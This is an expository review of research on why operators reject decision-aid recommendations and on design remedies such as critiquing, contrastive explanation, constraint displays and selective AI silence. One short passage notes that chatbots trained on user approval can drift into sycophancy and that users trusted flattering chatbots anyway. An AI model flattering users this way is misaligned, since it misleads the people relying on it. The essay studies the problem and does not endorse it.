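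Operators can also reject recommendations out of habit. The clothing chain Zara built a program to recommend prices for its clearance sales, and a 2008 pilot raised revenue by almost 6 percent. After the full launch in 2010, managers often ignored it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) found in *Believing in Analytics* that managers were more likely to depart from the recommended price when stock would take longer to sell out. Before the program, they had set prices by how quickly stock was selling, and they kept doing so even though the aim was to maximise revenue.

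Franchise managers had followed 46.4 percent of the recommendations, and this share rose by 9.5 percentage points after Zara displayed the expected revenue along with a figure to compare it with. The new display should have made little difference if these managers had been acting on special knowledge of their products. The study does not estimate the loss from each refusal, and the 6 percent gain in the pilot gives only a rough idea of it.

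Other companies' experience also suggests that human judgement is most useful in unusual cases. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* compares salespeople with a model of their own pricing behaviour. The model's pricing was usually more profitable, but the salespeople did better with uncommon products and unfamiliar clients, where past sales are presumably a poor guide.

Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) studied overrides at a car parts retailer. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca list it among studies that link departures from a system's recommendations to worse results. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests that the retailer's buyers could choose which products to stock and let the algorithm divide the stock between stores. The buyers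 would then contribute what they know about new products without having to review every decision.

### When the system is better than the person checking it

Refusals become more costly as a system improves, unless operators become more selective. Suppose people reject 10 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, which is close to what Suresh and colleagues found. For 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the results would be:

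| Accuracy of the system | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions | Compared with accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | 90 | 720 | +20 |
| 85% | 85 | 45 | 810 | −40 |
| 95% | 95 | 15 | 870 | −80 |
| 99% | 99 | 3 | 894 | −96 |

People make better decisions with a better system, but they fall further short of what the system would achieve alone. At these rates, checking no longer improves accuracy once the system is more than 75 percent accurate. If a 99 percent accurate system makes 1,000 recommendations, even someone who catches all ten errors will make the results worse by rejecting more than ten of the 990 right answers.

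Operators who learn that a system is nearly always right may reject far fewer of its answers. But in Suresh and colleagues' experiment, people who watched a video about the model's accuracy did not follow more accurate models more often, although accuracy ranged from 72 to 93 percent. Operators would also need to reconsider how often the system is right when they disagree with it. If an operator is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent of the system's, a system with 70 percent accuracy is right in 37 percent of their disagreements, and one with 99 percent accuracy is right in 96 percent.

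Companies face the same change when they let staff adjust prices. Columbia Business School describes an analysis of a firm whose sales force could vary prices locally. Centrally optimised prices for each market could have raised profit by up to an estimated 27 percent over what the firm earned with local discretion. This shows how overrides that improve on a crude price list can reduce profit when the alternative is a good algorithm.

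Operators still have a good reason to reject an advisory when they know a specific fact that the system lacks, such as an aircraft's speed reported by its pilot. But as the system improves, the feeling that an advisory looks odd becomes a weaker reason to reject it, because more of the odd-looking advisories will be sound.

How much this matters depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. With the 99 percent system in the table, people reject 33 right answers for every error they catch. That could be worthwhile in air traffic control, where refusing a sound advisory often adds a few miles to a flight and following a wrong one could cause a collision. In cancer diagnosis, a right answer that the physician rejects may be a missed tumour, so the same habit would start to harm patients much sooner.

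## Ways of presenting a recommendation that departs from the operator's plan

If more unexpected recommendations turn out to be sound, designers will gain more by presenting them well, as long as operators can still reject the bad ones.

### Matching the operator

Designers can train an aid on an operator's past choices so that it recommends what that person would probably have done. The mismatch account suggests this remedy, and the MUFASA replays give it moderate support. But Westin warns that personalised systems can influence acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform. For example, Lu and Yin's participants relied most on the model that had repeated the majority's mistakes.

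The physician who is right about 800 of 1,000 patients, working with the 90 percent aid, shows what matching could cost. Suppose the designers teach the aid to predict the physician's diagnosis and sometimes give that instead of its own:

| When the two differ, the aid gives the physician's diagnosis | Patients they agree about | Aid's correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 725 | 900 |
| Half the time | 863 | 850 |
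| Always | 1,000 | 800 |

The aid gets worse with each step, but a physician who judges it by how often its recommendations match their own opinion will think it is improving. In the last row, it only repeats what the physician already believes.

Chatbots could drift the same way if developers train them on users' approval. Participants in Maier and colleagues' study trusted the chatbots despite finding them sycophantic, so noticing flattery may not be enough to protect people from it.

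A designer could limit the loss by matching only the details that matter little to the quality of the solution. For example, an aid could choose the manoeuvre but leave eight miles between aircraft for a controller who prefers eight. Westin also suggests that some workplaces, such as the flight deck, may work better if everyone solves problems the same way. Two pilots share a cockpit, and advice tailored to one could surprise the other.

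### Critiquing the operator's plan

A critiquing system comments on the operator's plan instead of starting with one of its own. The controller would enter the right turn for A, and the aid would display a warning that the turn leads towards a third aircraft to the south. In *Critiquing*, a dissertation proposal on trauma care, Gertner (1994) argues that physicians should find this more acceptable because the system helps them develop their own plan and comments only on significant problems. This approach also makes contrastive explanation easier, because the operator has just entered the plan that the aid needs for the comparison.

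*Optimizing Radiologic Workup* (Swett, Rothschild and colleagues, 1989) describes DxCON, an experimental critiquing program that advised physicians on scans for patients whose jaundice might come from a blocked bile duct. The physician entered the patient's symptoms, any earlier scans and the scan they wanted next. In one example, the physician had ordered an ultrasound for a 74-year-old woman with severe abdominal pain whose CT scan had found nothing unusual.

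DxCON criticized both scans. According to its critique, ultrasound should have come first because it is cheap, portable and sensitive, and CT is the better starting point only for very obese patients, which did not apply to this woman. But the CT scan had been satisfactory and had left no question open, so an ultrasound would now add nothing. The program instead suggested a different scan, which can detect a blockage even when the bile ducts are not widened. A physician could check each reason against the patient's case, but could not have done so if the program had only recommended the other scan. Swett and colleagues report no trial with physicians, so the example shows what a critique looks like but not whether anyone would follow it.

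The cancer program ONCOCIN is the best-known case because its builders switched it from recommending to critiquing. Langlotz and Shortliffe described the critiquing version in 1983. The program still worked out its own treatment, but it asked for the physician's first. It then listed the significant differences and let the physician ask about each one.

According to Gertner, the builders switched to critiquing because physicians complained about having to justify every override. Those complaints were about extra work, and a physician who expected the program's dose but had a reason to change it would have been just as annoyed. The switch is therefore weak evidence that critiquing makes people accept surprising advice. The new version also took effort, because physicians had to ask for the explanation one item at a time, which Gertner considers too slow for emergencies.

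A critique also can't help someone who doesn't ask for one. Swett and colleagues acknowledge that DxCON could not help physicians who wrongly believed they knew which scan to order. They suggest building such a program into the hospital's ordering system, where it could check every request and comment only on the doubtful ones.

Gertner's own system, TraumaTIQ, took this approach. It inferred the physician's plan from the tests and treatments they ordered, so nobody had to describe the plan while treating a patient. It was designed to leave trivial differences and anything the physician already knew out of its comments. Because some orders take time to carry out, a physician could still cancel one after reading a comment.

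Expert judges reviewed 97 trauma cases and found the actual care unacceptable in 14 of them, compared with 4 for the plans produced by TraumAID, the program behind TraumaTIQ. This suggests that TraumaTIQ's comments would often have been worth making, but surgeons might still have ignored them.

A system that ignores minor differences also gives up some improvements. Without the third aircraft, the controller's right turn would be safe and the system would not comment, even though A would fly three miles farther than if it were slowed instead. Critiquing is therefore better suited to tasks where avoiding a bad plan matters more than finding the best one.

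### Explaining the difference

An aid that makes its own recommendation can try to correct whatever makes the operator's plan look better. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turned this into a search problem. A model, in their sense, describes the situation, the goal and the possible actions, including what each action does and costs. The machine has one model and the person has another, so a plan that is best in the machine's model may look poor in the person's. An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model, and it is complete if the machine's plan then comes out best:

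C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

Here π is the machine's plan and M′ is the person's model after the corrections. C(π, M′) is the cost of the plan in that model, and C*(M′) is the lowest cost of any plan in it. The search starts from the person's model, changes one fact at a time to match the machine's, and looks for the fewest corrections that meet this condition.

Suppose the controller scores plans by the extra distance they add and the attention they need, with lower scores being better, and has not noticed aircraft C to the south:

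| Plan | Controller's score | Score after learning about C |
|---|---|---|
| Turn A right | 3 | Ruled out |
| Slow A | 4 | 4 |
| Turn B left | 5 | 5 |

Once the operator knows about aircraft C, the right turn is ruled out and slowing A is the best remaining plan. "Aircraft C is south of the crossing" is therefore a complete explanation. The aid may also have data on a storm to the west that makes turning B left even worse, but slowing A is already better than that turn, so the shortest explanation omits the storm.

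An explanation that omits facts can stop making sense when the person learns more. In an example from Chakraborti and colleagues, a robot has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, and tucking in the arm also makes it crouch. A person who knows none of this sees no reason for the robot to tuck in its arm, and telling them that it cannot move with its arm out is enough to explain the step. But if they later learn that the robot must also crouch, the plan will seem to be missing a step until they hear that tucking in the arm makes it crouch. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer explanation that remains valid if the person later learns the facts it leaves out.

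The method assumes that the machine has an accurate copy of the person's model and that the person can find the best plan in it as well as the machine can. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a busy controller. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a version for cases where the person's exact model is unknown. It produces a single explanation that works for several possible models. If the aid could not tell which turn the controller preferred, it might have to mention both C and the storm.

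Explanations of the same length may also differ in value to users. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory. For example, if there were also a storm to the south that was enough by itself to rule out the right turn, the controller might prefer to hear about C, which is easy to check on the radar.

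Model reconciliation works best when the operator lacks a fact. The physician who declined a biopsy had the relevant facts but weighed the possible mistakes differently. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) points out that preferences could count as part of the model. But then reconciliation would mean correcting the physician's values, on which the aid has no special authority.

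An explanation of this kind can also expose the aid's mistakes. If the controller has heard B's pilot report 450 knots but the aid relies on the 480 in the flight plan, the explanation would show the difference, and the controller would immediately see the aid's error. But because the explanation lists only differences, it cannot reveal an error that the operator and the aid share. If the controller had also relied on the flight plan, the explanation would not mention B's speed.

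The empirical study *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested the method in a mock search-and-rescue task. Twenty-seven people saw a possibly outdated map of a damaged building and a robot's route through it. They gained 50 points for correctly judging whether the route was the best one, lost 20 for a wrong answer and lost 5 for requesting an explanation, which listed corrections to the map.

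Most people who asked for an explanation judged the route correctly. But the robot's corrections were always true, so people who believed them without thinking would also have done well. Participants also did not have to choose a route of their own first, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether such explanations can persuade someone to give up a plan.

In another part of the study, participants explained routes to an imaginary teammate by marking corrections on a map. The 12 people given no limit on length mostly listed every difference between the two maps. The 10 people told to use as little information as possible mostly produced the shortest complete explanation. Short explanations of this kind therefore seem natural to people, but mainly when they have a reason to be brief.

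An operator can also ask a contrastive question. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* treats such a question as an extra constraint on the problem. If the controller asks "why not turn A right?", the planner looks for the best plan that includes that turn, and the controller can compare that plan with the advisory. The aid then doesn't need to infer what the controller believes, but the controller has to take the time to ask.

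Experiments can easily miss people who would never ask for an explanation. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) compares two ways of getting explanations of a plan, fixed templates and conversation with a language model. The researchers kept only the 131 participants who had used the explanations at least once and met other criteria. The results therefore cannot show how many people would ignore the explanations, as many of Schaffer's self-assured players seem to have done.

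### A better plan or a shorter explanation

A machine can avoid some explaining by choosing a plan closer to what the person expects, but that plan may be less efficient. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a robot in a collapsed building whose commander expects it to take a route that is now blocked. The robot's best route goes through passages opened by the collapse, and explaining it takes three corrections to the commander's map. The robot could instead clear rubble from another corridor, which is more work but needs only one correction.

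Their program chooses the plan and explanation that minimise this total:

number of corrections + α × extra cost of the plan

The designer sets α, which is the number of corrections worth making to save one unit of plan cost. The search-and-rescue experiment gave these averages:

| Robot's plan | Corrections | Cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
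| What the person expects | None | 16 |

If these were three options for a single problem, their totals would be 2.5 for the best plan, 1 + 3α for the compromise and 10.5α for the expected plan. The expected plan would have the lowest total when α was below about 0.13, the compromise between 0.13 and 0.5, and the best plan above 0.5. These thresholds are only illustrative, because the averages come from different sets of problems. Still, avoiding surprise can add a lot to a plan's cost, since the expected plans cost nearly three times as much as the best ones.

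Participants asked for explanations less often when the route was the one they expected, the best on their own map, but they still asked about a third of the time. They may have been checking their own reasoning.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that combining a plan with an explanation can be especially effective when explaining takes far fewer resources than carrying out the plan. A line of text about aircraft C seems to meet that condition, since sending it takes almost no resources and a detour burns fuel. But Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out the time the person spends reading and checking, which may be the main burden for a controller with a dozen aircraft.

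The search can also be slow. On two sets of test problems, it took between 1 and 45 seconds when the models differed in two facts, but between 53 seconds and 93 minutes when they differed in ten. Computers are faster now, but an advisory about two converging aircraft is useful only for a few minutes.

### Explaining before the surprise

If an explanation arrives with the advisory, the controller may already have settled on a turn. *Explanation to Avert Surprise* (Gervasio, Myers and colleagues, 2018) proposes explaining earlier. It lists situations in which a machine should give its reasons before doing something that people might mistake for a fault. An aid for controllers could highlight aircraft C as soon as it became relevant, before displaying any advisory. A controller who already knew about C would be less likely to plan a right turn, so the advisory to slow A would be less likely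 to contradict the controller's plan.

LeMasurier (2024) reports some evidence for explaining early. People trusted a robot system more, thought it more intelligent, and found its explanations easier to understand when it predicted problems and explained them in advance than when it explained failures afterwards. These are ratings, though, and an operator might think well of an aid that gave early warnings and still refuse its next advisory. The robot was also explaining problems with its own task, not making recommendations.

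Explaining an event before it happens also takes more words than explaining it afterward. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that someone who sees a robot pass through a corridor they thought was blocked can work out for themselves that it is clear. An operator reading an advisory has no such evidence, because what it describes has not happened yet.

### Showing the constraints

Another approach is to show operators what is possible and let them choose, as the solution space diagram did in Westin's experiments. Such a display could mark every change of speed or heading that would cause a conflict. For aircraft A, it would mark speeds between about 453 and 509 knots on the present heading, and headings within about three degrees of the present one at the present speed. The controller could see that 450 knots works and 465 does not. The display would also mark any right turns that led towards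 aircraft C, so the controller would get the missing fact without a written explanation.

Each account of refusal gives a reason to expect this to help. Operators can see why a solution works and choose one that suits their own style. With no recommendation to disagree with, they have less reason to conclude that the system is wrong or to feel that a machine is overruling them. The trainees' extra speed changes suggest that the display may also bring operators closer to the aid's solutions before the aid recommends anything.

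*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared explanation with a related approach, showing people the information about the situation that the system had used. The 180 participants planned landing trajectories with recommendations from an AI system. Each saw that information, a one-sentence reason for the recommendation, both, or neither.

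People's final decisions agreed with the system equally often whether they saw the background information or the reason. But those who saw the background information relied on the system less when it was wrong and were better at identifying the conditions in which it failed. This may be because the reason always supported the recommendation, even when the recommendation was wrong. Both kinds of help increased mental effort by similar amounts. The comparison is imperfect because the results for the background information alone and for no help came from earlier experiments.

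Zhang, whose dissertation includes studies with pilots choosing diversion airports, also favours supporting the steps that lead to a decision. Explanations should show how the system's output fits what the user is trying to do, and any recommendation should come towards the end. If the mismatch account is right, pilots may refuse late recommendations more often than early ones, because by the time a late one arrives they will probably have a plan that it could contradict. They would also have more basis for judging the recommendation, so their refusals may be better informed.

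With a constraint display, operators also have to find a good solution themselves. Busy controllers tend to take the first solution that works, and a display that marks only conflicts will not show them that another would save three miles.

### Letting the operator adjust the recommendation

Intensive-care clinicians often accept only part of a recommendation, and a designer can make this easier by letting operators adjust it. If a controller agrees that A should slow down but wants eight miles between the aircraft, they could reduce its speed to about 436 knots instead of 450. Adjustment helps with differences in detail, such as the distance between aircraft. It may also make people more willing to use the aid, as it did with Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasts.

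An adjustment can ruin a sound recommendation, as slowing A only to 465 knots would. An adjustable advisory should therefore show the limits, let the controller choose any speed below about 452 knots, and warn against higher ones.

Adjustment also does little for an operator who wants a different kind of solution. No change to A's new speed will turn the advisory into a right turn, so the aid would have to produce a new plan. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) includes a version of this, in which participants chose one of two points in an AI-written plan where the revision would start, then received the revised plan. Before the revision, the researchers asked these participants how much they trusted the plan but not whether they would accept it, so we cannot tell from this study how many people would have refused the original plan but accepted the revised one.

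### Staying silent

An aid can also recommend less often. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who each made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's response and could then change their minds, but they never learned whether they had been right.

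In one group, the AI gave advice on every decision. In the other, it displayed "No advice available" for two decisions that the researchers had picked at random from the third to the sixth. The instructions had told this group that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to help. For the last two decisions, both groups received a sound recommendation that differed from what they had chosen. The table shows how often they accepted it:

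| | AI always gave advice | AI was sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their expertise highest (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among the less confident could be due to chance, but the two groups differed statistically significantly in how they responded to silence. The effect depended on how expert people thought they were, while their actual accuracy on the problems made no detectable difference to it.

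Silence seems to have preserved the self-rated experts' acceptance of advice rather than raised it. When their first choice was poor, those who always received advice accepted it 57 percent of the time early on and 41 percent later. Among those who experienced silences, acceptance was 61 percent early on and 67 percent later. Acceptance may have fallen in the first group because constant advice tires confident people.

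Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to reduced mental effort. Self-rated experts reported less effort when the AI was sometimes silent (2.14 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the researchers estimate that this accounted for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance.

Pointless disagreement is another possible cause. In cases where one group got no recommendation, the other got a recommendation to switch to a particular good answer, even if they had already chosen the other good one. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that people who had faced more disagreement accepted less advice later, but they had so few self-rated experts that they could have missed such an effect. If pointless disagreement was the cause, an aid could get the same benefit by not recommending switches between equally good options, much as TraumaTIQ's design left out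 trivial differences.

Silence also reduces the number of recommendations users can accept. If the acceptance rates in the table applied to all eight decisions, self-rated experts would accept about 3.1 recommendations when the AI always gave advice and 3.2 when it was silent twice. The others would accept 5.9 and 4.1. Random silence would barely increase acceptance among self-rated experts and would reduce it considerably among the others. A real system would have to withhold the advice that was least likely to help, and would need a way to tell which users would welcome the silence.

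Users also need to know what it means when a system gives no advice. A critiquing system makes no comment when it has found no serious fault in the plan, but in this experiment silence meant only that no advice was available. A controller who mistook it for approval might turn aircraft A right, towards aircraft C.
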